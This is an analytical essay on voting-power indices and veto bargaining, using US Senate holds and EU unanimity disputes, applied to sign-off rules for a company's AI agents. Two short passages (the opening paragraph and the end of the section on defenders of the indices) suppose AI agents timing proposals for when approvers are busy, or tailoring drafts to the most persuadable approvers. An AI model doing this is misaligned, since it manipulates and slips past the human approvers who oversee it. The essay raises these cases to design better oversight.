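A sign-off rule also has to specify how to count silence. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) note in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that an abstention in the EU's Council counts as a yes under unanimity and as a no under qualified majority voting. If the accounting company counted an unanswered request as a signature, unanimity would be much easier to reach, but the company's AI agents could also get proposals through by sending them when the approvers were busy.

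### Five equal approvers

If each of the accounting company's five approvers has one signature, each is equally likely to supply the last signature required, so the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.2 for everyone, whether the company requires three, four or five signatures. The index does not distinguish a rule that lets any one approver block a change from one that lets three approvers overrule the other two.

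Coleman's measures do distinguish them. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, argues that researchers have wrongly treated them as another version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index. If $\omega$ of the $2^n$ possible combinations of signatures and refusals are enough to act, Coleman's three measures are

$$A=\frac{\omega}{2^n}, \qquad P_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\omega}, \qquad I_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^n-\omega}.$$

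The group's power to act, $A$, is the share of all combinations of approvers that succeed. An approver's power to prevent action, $P_i$, is the share of successful combinations that would fail if that approver withdrew. An approver's power to initiate action, $I_i$, is the share of failing combinations that would succeed if that approver signed.

Five approvers can sign or refuse in 32 combinations. Under unanimity, only one combination succeeds, and any approver can block it. If four signatures are enough, six combinations succeed, one with all five signatures and five with exactly four. A given approver's signature is essential in four of the six, so that approver's power to prevent action is 4/6, or 0.67.

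| Signatures needed | Combinations that succeed, out of 32 | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 16 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 31 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The Penrose–Banzhaf index is low under unanimity, even though everyone has a veto. If the other four approvers sign or refuse at random, at least one of them usually refuses, so the fifth person's decision rarely changes the outcome. The index is an average (the harmonic mean) of the power to prevent and the power to initiate, and under unanimity an approver has full power to prevent but almost no power to initiate.

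The last row describes an emergency stop that any one person can trigger. Leech's example is a fire alarm, which anyone can raise and others can do little to prevent. Coleman observed that false alarms are hard to restrain because one person can cause them but a group has to agree to curb them. If any of the five approvers can halt the agents' billing, the company can expect a quick response to double charges and perhaps some unnecessary halts.

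Real reforms can also change a group's ability to act while barely changing its members' relative power. Today's EU Council takes many decisions by a qualified majority of 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) reports that different thresholds could raise the share of winning coalitions from 13.2 to 20.8 percent without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik value by more than 3.5 percent.

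### One compulsory signature

Now suppose the company requires three of five signatures, including the lawyer's. The lawyer is pivotal whenever at least two others come earlier in the order, which happens in three of the five possible positions. The lawyer's Shapley–Shubik value is therefore 0.6, and the other four approvers have 0.1 each. If approving a product released a million-dollar bonus for the signatories to divide by bargaining, the index would predict an average of $600,000 for the lawyer and $100,000 for each colleague.

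This change also reduces the number of successful combinations from 16 to 11. The lawyer's power to prevent action rises from 0.375 to 1, while each colleague's falls to 0.27. The lawyer still cannot approve anything alone, and the lawyer's power to initiate action is 0.52. The United States is in a similar position at the International Monetary Fund. Leech notes that the voting system there guarantees it a veto over certain important decisions but does not let it dictate them.

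The company could give the other four approvers a veto as well. The lawyer could still block every change, but would have much less bargaining power, with a Shapley–Shubik value of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Anyone who wanted something in return for a signature would be competing with four others who could demand the same. However, the company could then act in only one of the 32 possible combinations of approvals and refusals, the one in which all five approve. Having a single compulsory approver makes decisions easier to reach than requiring unanimity, but it concentrates the opportunity for hold-ups in one person.

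### The case against power indices

The Penrose–Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of voters as equally likely. Garrett and Tsebelis object that both approaches ignore what governments want. In their example, seven governments have one vote each and are numbered from least to most favourable to European integration, and a proposal needs five votes to pass. There are 21 ways to choose five governments out of seven, and the indices give each government the same power.

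Most of these coalitions make no political sense. If governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 all prefer a proposal to the status quo, government 5 does too, because its position lies between those of 4 and 6. Garrett and Tsebelis therefore count only coalitions of neighbours, which leaves 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Each of the three central governments belongs to all three coalitions and so has 3/15 of the power, while governments 1 and 7 belong to only one each and have 1/15. Garrett and Tsebelis argue that, by counting every coalition, power indices overrated the United Kingdom, which had as many votes as Germany but was often isolated.

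Felsenthal and Machover reply that the test should also apply to the governments voting no. Governments 2 to 6 could not form a coalition either, because governments 1 and 7 would have to reject the same proposal from opposite ends of the line. This correction changes the fractions, but central governments still belong to more winning coalitions than those at the ends.

The same problem arises with the accounting company's advertising budget after it has drifted to 8 million dollars under a four-of-five rule. Coleman's formula gives each of the five approvers the same power to prevent action, 0.67. But the approver who prefers 7 million determines how far the company can cut spending, because the approvers who prefer 2, 4 and 5 million all want a cut and the one who prefers 9 million cannot block it alone.

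Garrett and Tsebelis also object that the indices leave out who writes the proposal, which can matter as much as who votes on it. Their 1999 article *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* argues that even sophisticated indices cannot capture this. Several studies, for example, classify the Commission as a null player in the EU's ordinary legislative procedure because the Council and the Parliament can prompt it to submit a proposal, yet it drafts the text from which they start. An index of the human approvers' votes would similarly omit the accounting company's AI management, even if the AI wrote every proposal they saw.

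### What the defenders say the indices are for

Felsenthal and Machover agree that the indices do not measure who actually gets their way. The indices measure the power a voting rule would give its members if nobody knew who they were or what they wanted. Equal voting power is then like equality before the law, which gives people the same rights but not the same success. Felsenthal and Machover think a constitution should not be fitted to current preferences, because those change. Britain and Spain might disagree sharply about fishing but hold similar views on another question. Comparing a member's actual influence with its formal power, as measured by the indices, can also show how much of that influence comes from alliances and shared views.

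Part of the dispute is over whether to treat every outcome as equally likely when nobody knows how the members will vote. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis argue that the results depend heavily on how researchers divide up the possibilities. For example, an approver who can accept or reject a proposal would be assumed to accept it half the time, but only a third of the time if "reject" and "send back for changes" counted as separate possibilities. Felsenthal and Machover consider the assumption safe when there is a fixed list of distinct outcomes, such as the 64 ways in which six governments can vote yes or no. Leech is more pragmatic, arguing in *The utility of the voting power approach* (2003) that the assumption's usefulness depends on the purpose.

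Felsenthal and Machover's reply on agenda control is less convincing. They point out that researchers can combine several voting bodies into one large rule and calculate indices for the whole. Such a model can represent a parliament's veto over a council's decision, but it covers only yes-or-no votes, so it leaves out how the proposal came to be written.

The two sides are closer in practice than their argument suggests. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, compared proposed rules for an EU of 25 members by the share of possible coalitions that would win, which is Coleman's power to act. The share was 3.6 percent under the rules of the Treaty of Nice, 22.5 percent under a proposal to simplify them and 10.1 percent under the eventual compromise. Tsebelis explained that nobody yet knew the new members' preferences, and that he wanted to assess the Council's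 ability to act rather than each government's power. He also warned that winning coalitions might form very often, even if they were a small share of those possible, if countries wanted nearly the same things.

His warning applies to the 1/32 figure for unanimous sign-off, which does not mean that five approvers will reject 31 of every 32 proposals. If each approver independently signed 90 percent of proposals, 59 percent would pass under unanimity, 92 percent under a four-of-five rule and 99 percent under a three-of-five rule. Approvers with the same information and incentives would agree even more often.

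For a sign-off rule, the indices are most useful before the company has chosen its approvers. They can show that an outside director's vote will never count, that one compulsory signature carries six times the bargaining weight of the others, or that moving from four signatures to five greatly reduces the number of ways to approve a correction. Predicting whether five particular people will correct a particular drift also requires knowing the outcome each one prefers, the default, and who drafts the proposal. An AI system that drafts proposals could also learn which approvers are easiest to persuade and write for them. The assumption that everyone signs or refuses at random would then make the indices a poor guide to how much protection the rule gives.

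## One senator's hold: Tuberville and the military promotions of 2023

Power indices do not show what a person can demand in return for a vote. That depends on how badly the others want to act and what else they could do. The US Senate is a good place to study this because any of its hundred members can hold up routine business. In 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, delayed several hundred military promotions for about ten months. He objected to a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions, not to the officers, so the gridlock interval does little to explain the delay.

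### How a hold works

The Senate has to confirm the senior officials, judges and military officers whom the president nominates. Its full procedure is slow, so it usually uses unanimous consent instead. A senator asks the chamber to approve a nominee, or a long list of them, and if nobody objects, the Senate confirms them at once by voice vote. To place a hold, a senator tells a party leader that they would object. Rybicki, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, testified that the majority leader then usually doesn't make the request and may try to address the senator's concerns. The practice is informal, and senators use it for various purposes, including getting notice of upcoming business, according to the CRS's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017).

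If a senator does object, the others can still confirm the nominee. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, at least sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, the Senate waits two days and votes on the motion, and up to two more hours of debate follow before the final vote. Each of the two votes takes about fifteen minutes, so one nominee can take two and a half hours. Several nominees can go through the two-day wait together, but each one adds to the hours of debate and voting. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate may therefore choose not to take up some nominees at all.

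A hold is formally a power to delay, but it works like a veto when the Senate has too little time, or too little interest in the nominee, to go around it.

### Ten months without promotions

Tuberville opposed, and considered illegal, a policy that gave service members leave and travel support if they had to travel for reproductive care that the military does not cover, including abortion and in vitro fertilization. According to The Conversation, he wanted the Senate to vote on a Democratic bill that would have written the policy into law. If the bill passed, he would give up his hold, and if it failed, he wanted the Pentagon to end the policy.

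Senators had objected to promotions before, but usually for reasons specific to one officer. Tuberville objected to all generals and admirals awaiting a floor vote. He was blocking 273 promotions by 12 September 2023, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Holds on Military Promotions* (2023), and more than 400 by early December. PBS reported that the Pentagon had warned the number could reach 650 by the end of the year.

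A CRS memo, quoted in the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Statement on Blocked Military Promotions*, estimated that confirming the officers one at a time would take 689 hours and 20 minutes of floor time, plus two days at the start. The floor time alone is about 86 eight-hour days with no other business.

Tuberville answered such complaints by saying that the Senate was wasting time anyway. In May he said it had already taken more than 30 days off that year, enough time to have confirmed everyone. He had a point about the Senate's work habits, but at two and a half hours per officer, 30 eight-hour days would have been enough to confirm only about 96 officers, about a third of the September backlog.

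The delay fell mainly on people who had no say over the policy. For a time the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all lacked a confirmed chief. Families could not move to their next posting. An officer who could not leave a post also kept a successor from taking it. The Association of Defense Communities (2023) reported that Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the nominee to lead the Navy, told senators that recovery would take years and that moving the three-star officers alone would take three to four months.

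Tuberville repeatedly refused Democrats' requests for unanimous consent. When they tried to promote Rear Admiral Yvette Davids in June, he said in the Congressional Record (2023) that it was their ninth attempt. Democrats at first ruled out separate votes on the top commanders. Senator Tim Kaine argued in Federal Times that such votes would favour the top brass and punish everybody else. But in September the Senate voted separately on a few of the most senior officers, including the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

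Tuberville's own party lost patience in the autumn. A Republican colleague who had defended his holds for months suggested that he release the officers and instead block the nominee for under secretary of defense for policy, the official responsible for the issue. That would have kept some pressure on the Pentagon with much less harm to the services. Tuberville had said that he would not stand in the way if the Senate took up officers one at a time, so his colleagues began doing so on 1 November (Congressional Record, 2023). They spent more than four hours asking for unanimous consent on 61 officers, and he stayed to object to each one (The Washington Times, 2023). He apparently wanted a full recorded vote on each officer.

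Later that month the Senate Rules Committee approved a temporary exception that would have let the Senate confirm most of the officers in groups. It needed 60 votes on the floor, so at least nine Republicans had to support it. On 5 December, before it came to a vote, Tuberville dropped his holds on all but about a dozen four-star officers, and the Senate confirmed more than 400 people that day. He dropped the remaining holds two weeks later, although the Pentagon had not changed its policy.

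### A hold that won something

Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator from North Dakota, had more success with a hold in 2026 than Tuberville did in 2023. He objected to a 2024 Fish and Wildlife Service rule on wetland easements, agreements that restrict how landowners may drain wetlands. Cramer said the rule kept farmers' drainage pipes too far from protected wetlands. In August he placed a hold on President Trump's civilian nominees until the administration agreed to change the policy (Willson, 2026, *Cramer puts hold on Trump picks in feud over wetland policy*).

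In September the Interior Department announced that it would expand a pilot project reviewing the easements and take advice from North Dakota farmers. Cramer then let through the nominees for secretary of labor and deputy secretary of health, but kept dozens of others waiting. Miranda (2026), in *Outraged over 'illegal' wetlands rule, Sen. Cramer blocks dozens of Trump nominees*, quotes him saying his landowners needed "results, not commitments". The head of the Fish and Wildlife Service visited North Dakota in October, and Cramer promised to release a few more nominees.

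This was a partial success, since the rule was still in force in early November. Cramer had two advantages over Tuberville. First, the administration could accept his demand more easily because it had been planning to roll back a wetland policy. It had paused that plan just before his hold, after opposition from duck hunters and prominent Republicans (Willson, 2026, *Fish and Wildlife Service pauses plan to change wetlands policy*). Second, by releasing nominees a few at a time, Cramer could reward each step the administration took and keep the rest as leverage, while Tuberville demanded one large change and offered little in return for a smaller one.

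The timing also strengthened Cramer's leverage. Republicans had lost their Senate majority in the November elections, and Democrats were unlikely to advance Trump's nominees once they took control. KFGO's *Sen. Cramer continues to block Trump nominees over Fish and Wildlife easements* (2026) reported that Republicans would probably use their remaining weeks to confirm as many as they could. A month's delay in December could therefore keep a nominee from ever taking office, rather than just postponing the start as it would have in August.

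### What a veto is worth

People faced with a hold can wait, go around it, or pay the holder to lift it. They will not pay more than the cheaper of the other two choices would cost them. If $W$ is the cost of waiting for as long as the holder could keep refusing, and $G$ is the cost of going around, the most that the holder can extract is

$$\min(W, G).$$

This is a ceiling. The holder may settle for less, especially if waiting hurts the holder too.

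Suppose the accounting company's lawyer refuses to sign for a new product until the legal budget goes up. Each week of delay costs the company $50,000 in lost sales, and the lawyer could plausibly hold out for ten weeks, so $W$ is $500,000. The owners could instead remove the lawyer from the list of approvers for $200,000, including the cost of advice and finding a replacement. The lawyer can therefore get at most $200,000. If the product were less urgent and each week of delay cost only $5,000, the ceiling would fall to $50,000 and the owners would not need to remove the lawyer.

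Now suppose the lawyer asks for only $80,000. For one product, paying the lawyer is cheaper. But if the company releases six products a year and the lawyer asks for $80,000 each time, the owners pay $480,000 a year, compared with a one-time $200,000 for a new approver. The lawyer may keep the veto for years by using it sparingly, but charging for every signature gives the owners a good reason to remove it.

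The Senate's choices have a similar structure. A hold on one officer gives a senator very little leverage, because the Senate can get around it in two and a half hours. Getting around holds on 273 officers takes 689 hours, but the political difficulty of changing the procedure hardly depends on how many officers are waiting. Once voting on each officer is a greater burden than adopting a new rule, adding more officers to the hold gives the holder no more leverage and gives more senators a reason to support the new rule.

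Tuberville's demand may also have been above the ceiling from the start. The administration wanted to keep its travel policy, and giving in could have encouraged other senators to hold up promotions for their own causes. Conceding could therefore have hurt the administration much more than losing that one policy.

### Veto players in the laboratory

Economists have studied the same kind of bargaining in committees that divide money. In the basic model, one member proposes a split and the others vote on it. If it fails, the sum shrinks and someone makes a new proposal. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, showed that when one member has a veto, the members without one get nothing. The veto player can hold out against any split that gives the others much, and the others cannot pass anything without the veto player's consent.

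The result is less extreme when delay is costly. Take a committee of three in which each member is equally likely to propose, and a split needs two votes, including the veto player's. If the money shrinks to a fraction $\delta$ of its previous amount after each failure, the standard model gives the veto player an expected share of

$$\frac{2-\delta}{6-5\delta}.$$

If nothing disappears after a failure, $\delta$ is 1 and the veto player gets everything, as in Winter's result. If 5 percent disappears after each failure, the veto player's expected share is 84 percent. If half disappears, it is 43 percent, not far above the one third that each member would expect if nobody had a veto. An approver's veto is worth most when the decision can wait, as long as the approver loses as much from the delay as everyone else.

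Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested this kind of bargaining with real people. They compared committees with and without a veto player, and urgent committees with non-urgent ones. The money being divided shrank after each failed proposal, by 50 percent in the urgent committees and 5 percent in the others, according to the abstract of Sung's dissertation, *Essays on veto bargaining games*. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide, which wasted money, and their decisions had less support. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. The veto also substantially increased the power of whoever proposed the split, which suggests that an approver who can both draft and block proposals is in a particularly strong position.

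Budgets and instructions usually stay in force until someone replaces them, which a model of a single division of money leaves out. In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) had committees bargain repeatedly, with each agreed division becoming the status quo for the next round. In theory, the veto player ends up with almost everything, even from an equal start. It can win the vote it needs by favouring one member at another's expense, then block any attempt to take the gain back. Nunnari's laboratory experiments supported the main predictions. At the accounting company, the lawyer could bargain for a slightly larger legal budget with each product and refuse every later cut.

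An approver's leverage also depends on what they would receive if talks failed. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) found that under unanimity, members who would receive more in that case get a higher payoff. Under majority rule, the same advantage can reduce their payoff, because the others can form a majority without the member who asks for most. An outside director with no bonus at stake could therefore outlast a chief executive whose pay depends on the product, but only if the rules require the director's signature.

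These experiments give the committee no way to remove the veto or vote around it. In the formula, $G$ is infinite, so only losses from waiting limit what the veto player can take. That is probably the main reason veto players do so well in theory while Tuberville got nothing.

### The Senate changes its procedure

The Senate made it permanently easier to get around holds in September 2025. By then Republicans had the majority, and the dispute was over civilian nominees. Democrats were withholding unanimous consent so widely that every nominee confirmed that year had needed a roll-call vote.

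The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes how the majority changed the procedure. John Thune, the majority leader, listed 48 nominees in one resolution that would let the Senate consider them together. The presiding officer ruled that ending debate on the resolution required three fifths of the Senate, but on 11 September a simple majority overturned the ruling by 53 votes to 45. On 17 September senators did the same, by 52 to 47, for the vote on the nominees themselves. The Senate confirmed all 48 the next day.

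A group of nominees now goes through two stages, each with up to 30 hours of debate after a vote to limit it. This can take ten days or more, but it takes no longer for 300 nominees than for 48. Under a procedure like this, the 273 officers of September 2023 would have needed about 60 hours of debate instead of 689 hours of floor time.

The new procedure covers most civilian posts in the executive branch. It excludes federal judges with life tenure and 21 of the highest offices, such as the secretaries of state and defense. It also excludes the routine lists, mostly of military promotions, that the Senate normally approves in bulk by unanimous consent. Generals and admirals whose nominations have their own numbers on the Senate's calendar, as Davids's did in 2023, seem to qualify for the new procedure. A senator could still hold up the routine lists, so the change does not fully rule out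 another blockade of military promotions.

The effect on civilian nominees was immediate. By 7 October 2025, the Senate had confirmed 298 of them that year, 36 percent in the second group, according to the Senate Republican Leader's office (2025). The first two groups together made up just over half the total. The Senate has continued to use the procedure, adopting another resolution covering dozens of nominees in July 2026 (Quiñones, 2026, *Energy, environment nominees move closer to confirmation*).

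Democrats therefore lost most of the leverage they had gained by objecting to every nominee. But Cramer's hold, placed almost a year after the change, still worked. The majority party now decides which nominees go into a group. It no longer needs the consent of all hundred senators, but Republicans have let their own members keep people out. A single Republican senator can object to any nominee in a group, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump's Diplomatic Nominees* (2026). Each member of the majority therefore still has an informal veto.

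Two Republicans blocked nominees this way in December 2026, when their party was putting together its last large group before losing control of the Senate. Thom Tillis objected to Trump's choices for ambassador to Jamaica and Slovakia over their responses to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He and Mitch McConnell both objected to Nate Morris, the nominee for Colombia, who had run a campaign advertisement with a cardboard McConnell in the back of a garbage truck. Raw Story's *Knives out as Senate GOP turns on itself* (2026) reported that all three nominees were left out and that a Republican colleague called it malpractice to leave the Colombia post vacant. Tillis and McConnell were both retiring, so their party had little left to offer or threaten them with. Republican leaders could have tried to confirm the three by majority vote, but that would have meant fighting their own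 colleagues over three embassies during some of their last weeks in control.

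## Unanimity in the EU Council: Hungary's vetoes and the ways around them

Tuberville's colleagues could have changed the procedure he used if enough of them had wanted to. EU governments find this much harder, because abolishing a national veto requires the consent of every government that holds one.

The EU adopts about 80 percent of its laws by qualified majority. Unanimity remains the rule for foreign and security policy, defence, the admission of new members, treaty changes and parts of the budget, according to *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). It also applies to taxation, and to sanctions, which are part of foreign policy. On these subjects, any one of the 27 governments can stop the other 26. Ministers take most of the decisions in the Council, and heads of government settle the largest questions at summits of the European Council.

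### Who uses the veto

Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, keeps a count of vetoes. On his EU data website, *euverse*, he describes the count as covering every member state's veto on a Council file since 2010, based on the public record. By March 2026 it had reached 48, of which Hungary had cast 21, Poland seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria two each.

The count gives a blocked statement the same weight as a blocked loan, and it leaves out threats that worked. Ovádek (2025) considers actual vetoes only a small part of how the veto is used, because other governments often give in to a threat or offer compensation. Hungary's use of the veto also grew quickly. Nine of the 18 statements and decisions it had blocked by March 2025 dated from after the start of October 2023.

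Even so, 48 vetoes in about sixteen years is a small number for 27 governments that disagree about a lot. Raissar (2025), in *The prohibition on veto use*, studied EU sanctions against Russia, Belarus and Turkey, using official documents and interviews with diplomats. She argues that governments follow an unwritten rule against vetoing sanctions unless a vital national interest is at stake. They accept sanctions they would prefer to block because they expect other governments to retaliate against a veto. If she is right, unanimity works tolerably well as long as every government fears retaliation. Hungary under Viktor Orbán, its prime minister until 2026, apparently feared it less than most.

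### Ten billion euros and an empty chair

Hungary's best-known bargain, if it was one, took place over two days in December 2023. The European Commission had frozen some of Hungary's cohesion funds, which help poorer members invest, over rule-of-law concerns. Orbán called this "financial blackmail" (Liboreiro, 2023, *Brussels releases €10 billion in frozen EU funds for Hungary*). EU leaders were about to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and whether to give it a large aid package. Orbán's government was stalling the aid and said it would block the talks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU Commission unblocks $11 billion for Hungary ahead of summit* (2023).

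On 13 December, the day before the summit, the Commission released €10.2 billion. At the summit, Orbán left the room and the other 26 leaders approved the membership talks. He still blocked the aid, and the leaders did not agree on it until February 2024.

This sequence is well documented, but the idea that it was a trade is an inference. The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had met a condition on fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *European Commission releases €10.2 billion in cohesion funds to Hungary* reports that the Commission called its assessment "in-depth". Hungary had changed its laws to strengthen the independence of its judges. According to Newsday (2023), the Commission also argued that Hungary could have sued it for withholding money that Hungary was now entitled to. About €21 billion from various EU funds stayed frozen.

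The Commission also had a 90-day limit for assessing the reforms and had almost reached it, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). Hungary published the required law on 13 December and notified Brussels early that afternoon, and the Commission decided the same day.

International IDEA's *EU Commission unblocks EUR 10.2 billion in cohesion funds* (2023) records that some observers nevertheless saw the release as part of the negotiations over Ukraine. The German broadcaster DW reported the following month that many members of the European Parliament were furious and threatened legal action. The 90-day limit does not settle whether the release was linked to the negotiations, because the clock stopped whenever the Commission put a question to Hungary, so both sides could influence when the time ran out.

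Other leaders may also have pressured Orbán into standing aside. FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, cites the coffee break as an example of Hungary withdrawing a veto after key governments pushed back forcefully. Hungary could have met the legal conditions, hurried to do so before the summit, and also yielded to pressure. The evidence of a deal is circumstantial, but the timing makes it hard to believe that nobody connected the two decisions.

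If there was a trade, the other governments got little from it, because Hungary gave up its objection to one step in a long process but kept its veto over the aid and every later step towards membership. By leaving the room, Orbán also avoided voting for something he had told Hungarians he opposed. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that governments often use vetoes close to elections to show voters that they are standing up to Brussels.

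### Policies that end unless everyone renews them

Hungary could also threaten existing EU policies. The EU's main economic sanctions against Russia, for example, expired every six months unless all 27 governments renewed them. Twice a year, therefore, any one government could threaten to end the existing sanctions as well as block new ones.

A veto is worth much more when existing sanctions need unanimous renewal than when they continue by default. Suppose the other 26 governments value the existing sanctions at €10 billion and a proposed new package at €1 billion. If the existing sanctions continue by default, a government that blocks the new package deprives the others of €1 billion. If the existing sanctions are about to lapse, it can threaten the others with a loss of €10 billion, or €11 billion if both questions come up together. Its opinion of sanctions may be the same in both cases,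 and it may not even want them to end.

EU practice adds to this leverage. The treaties provide for a unanimous decision on the general approach to a problem and then a qualified-majority vote on the measures that carry it out. *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that governments have merged the two steps into one unanimous decision. A single government can therefore hold up the measures as well as the general approach.

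Expiry dates force governments to review a policy and keep them from being bound forever by something they agreed to once. But they help only governments that would rather have no policy than the present one. A Baltic government that wanted tougher sanctions on Russia could not get them by refusing to renew the existing sanctions, because those would then lapse.

### Four ways around a veto

Constructive abstention lets a government stay out of a foreign-policy decision without blocking it. Kiorri (2026), in *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, counts two uses. Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU set up a mission in Kosovo, and Ireland, Austria and Malta abstained in 2022 when it began to pay for lethal weapons for Ukraine. The three did not want to help pay for weapons but were willing to let the others do so. The procedure is useless against a government that wants to stop the decision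 or wants something in return for letting it through.

Passerelle clauses let the European Council move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting without changing the treaties. EU leaders have not used one since the clauses came into force in 2009, because doing so requires unanimity. The clause for foreign policy also excludes decisions with military or defence implications, as Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports.

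A third option is to go ahead without the objector. Under enhanced cooperation, nine or more members can adopt a common policy that applies only to them. In December 2025 the EU agreed on a €90 billion loan for Ukraine this way, with an opt-out for Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Hungary later moved to veto the arrangement anyway, in a separate dispute with Ukraine over the Druzhba oil pipeline. Nguyen told Kiorri that she thought this was the first time a government had vetoed something after agreeing not to.

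Governments can also sign their own treaty outside the EU, but Ovádek warns that such agreements receive less scrutiny than EU decisions. EU leaders have also begun to issue two sets of summit conclusions, one from all 27 and another on Ukraine from 26. Nguyen thinks this makes the EU look unable to act together.

The fourth and probably most powerful method is to choose a different legal basis. The EU has been able to regulate its internal market by qualified majority since 1987, and the Commission can word proposals on many subjects so that they count as market regulation. Ovádek reports that these subjects now include defence procurement, which people once thought impossible to decide by majority. In June and July 2026, some governments tried to restrict imports from Israeli settlements through trade policy, where a majority can be enough, instead of through sanctions.

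The most important example is the Russian money frozen in the EU. Until December 2025, the freeze depended on the same unanimous renewals as other sanctions, so one government could have released the assets by refusing to renew it. *EU seeks to circumvent national vetoes* (thepublic.info) describes how the EU then extended the freeze under Article 122, an emergency clause that allows decisions by qualified majority. Hungary kept its veto over foreign policy but could no longer threaten to end the freeze.

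Lawyers disagree about whether this was legitimate. Supporters consider it a proper use of the treaties' flexibility in a crisis. Critics told Kiorri that Article 122 is easy to abuse because it does not define an emergency. The EU's Court of Justice could still annul decisions that rest on it, so anyone who relies on such a workaround risks having to undo the decision later.

Under Article 7 of its main treaty, the EU could also suspend the voting rights of a government that seriously breaches the EU's values. All the other governments must agree, and at most times more than one government has had reason to fear the procedure. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. It closed the Polish case in 2024, and the Hungarian one stalled.

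### The veto after Orbán

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in office, but his successor, Péter Magyar, also blocked progress on Ukraine's membership. The EU negotiates membership in six groups of subjects, called clusters, and every government must agree to open each one. h.ua's *Угорщина знову заблокувала відкриття останніх переговорних кластерів України з ЄС* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

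The EU opened the first cluster on 15 June. In late June Hungary refused to sign a letter needed to open more, and the governments compromised by opening only the external relations cluster in July. Hungary then blocked the next two clusters for several months. When it blocked them for the third time, on 1 September, it promised to stop if Ukraine made progress on the rights of its Hungarian minority, according to Népszava's *Blokkolta a Magyar-kormány Ukrajna EU-csatlakozási folyamatának folytatását* (2026). Ukraine changed its minority education law, and the EU opened both clusters on 13 October.

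Hungary refused to clear the last two clusters on 20 October and again a week later. In November it withdrew its objections, which it had never explained. PRO TV Chișinău's *Ungaria renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE* (2026) reported that diplomats suspected the new government did not want Hungarian voters to think it too accommodating towards Kyiv. As of 20 November, ambassadors and ministers of all 27 countries still had to agree on a common position before the clusters could formally open.

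Like Senator Cramer, who released nominees a few at a time, Magyar's government could give up one block and keep others. But its demand, about how Ukraine treats its minorities, was relevant to whether Ukraine should join the EU, whereas Orbán's demand about the route of an oil pipeline had little to do with whether Ukraine should receive a loan. Ukraine could also meet Magyar's demand by passing a law, which was an easy way to end a blockage that had lasted for months.

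### Eleven governments ask for fewer vetoes

On 1 September 2026, the day of Hungary's third refusal, Euronews reported on a letter in which eleven governments asked the EU to limit foreign-policy vetoes. The signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. According to *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026), they wanted governments to abstain constructively more often, cooperate sincerely, stop linking foreign-policy decisions to "essentially unrelated" issues and give good reasons when they block something. They also wanted the EU to explore how to move some decisions to qualified majority voting.

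Most of this depends on governments choosing to behave better, because nobody would have the power to make them. The ban on linkage would be especially hard to enforce. Euronews (2026) notes that the EU has no formal way to tell a veto that protects sovereignty from one used as leverage, and governments present every veto as protecting sovereignty. Patrick Müller, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary tried to hide the links it made. Admitting to them would have weakened its legal and political position.

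The proposal on majority voting would itself need unanimity. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) describes this contradiction as built into the treaties. It also defends the veto, arguing that a sovereign government must be able to refuse a common position it believes would damage a vital interest, and that the right to abstain is no substitute.

Small countries have good reason to take this argument seriously. Under qualified majority voting, a blocking minority normally needs at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are one government short and together have about 1.4 percent of the population. If the larger countries negotiated a settlement with Russia that the Baltic states thought dangerous, the three would need a great deal of help to stop the EU from adopting it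 by majority. None of them signed the letter, but size is not the whole explanation, because Luxembourg did sign.

The veto also protects small countries even when they never use it. If larger governments know that Estonia can refuse, they have to find out what Estonia wants before they write a proposal. Ovádek's count includes only the proposals that somebody blocked, so it cannot show how often this happens and is better evidence of the veto's drawbacks than of its benefits.

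### Leverage on a small human board

The accounting company's five approvers resemble the EU's governments more than they resemble senators. Each can block a reserved action, and each needs the other four to get anything approved. An unwritten rule against frivolous refusals could easily develop among them. It would discourage the lawyer from withholding a signature to get a larger legal budget. But it could be dangerous in AI oversight, because a head of security who expects the others to retaliate may approve a product that seems unsafe, just as EU governments approve sanctions they dislike. The company would want its approvers to be reluctant to bargain with their signatures but quite willing to refuse.

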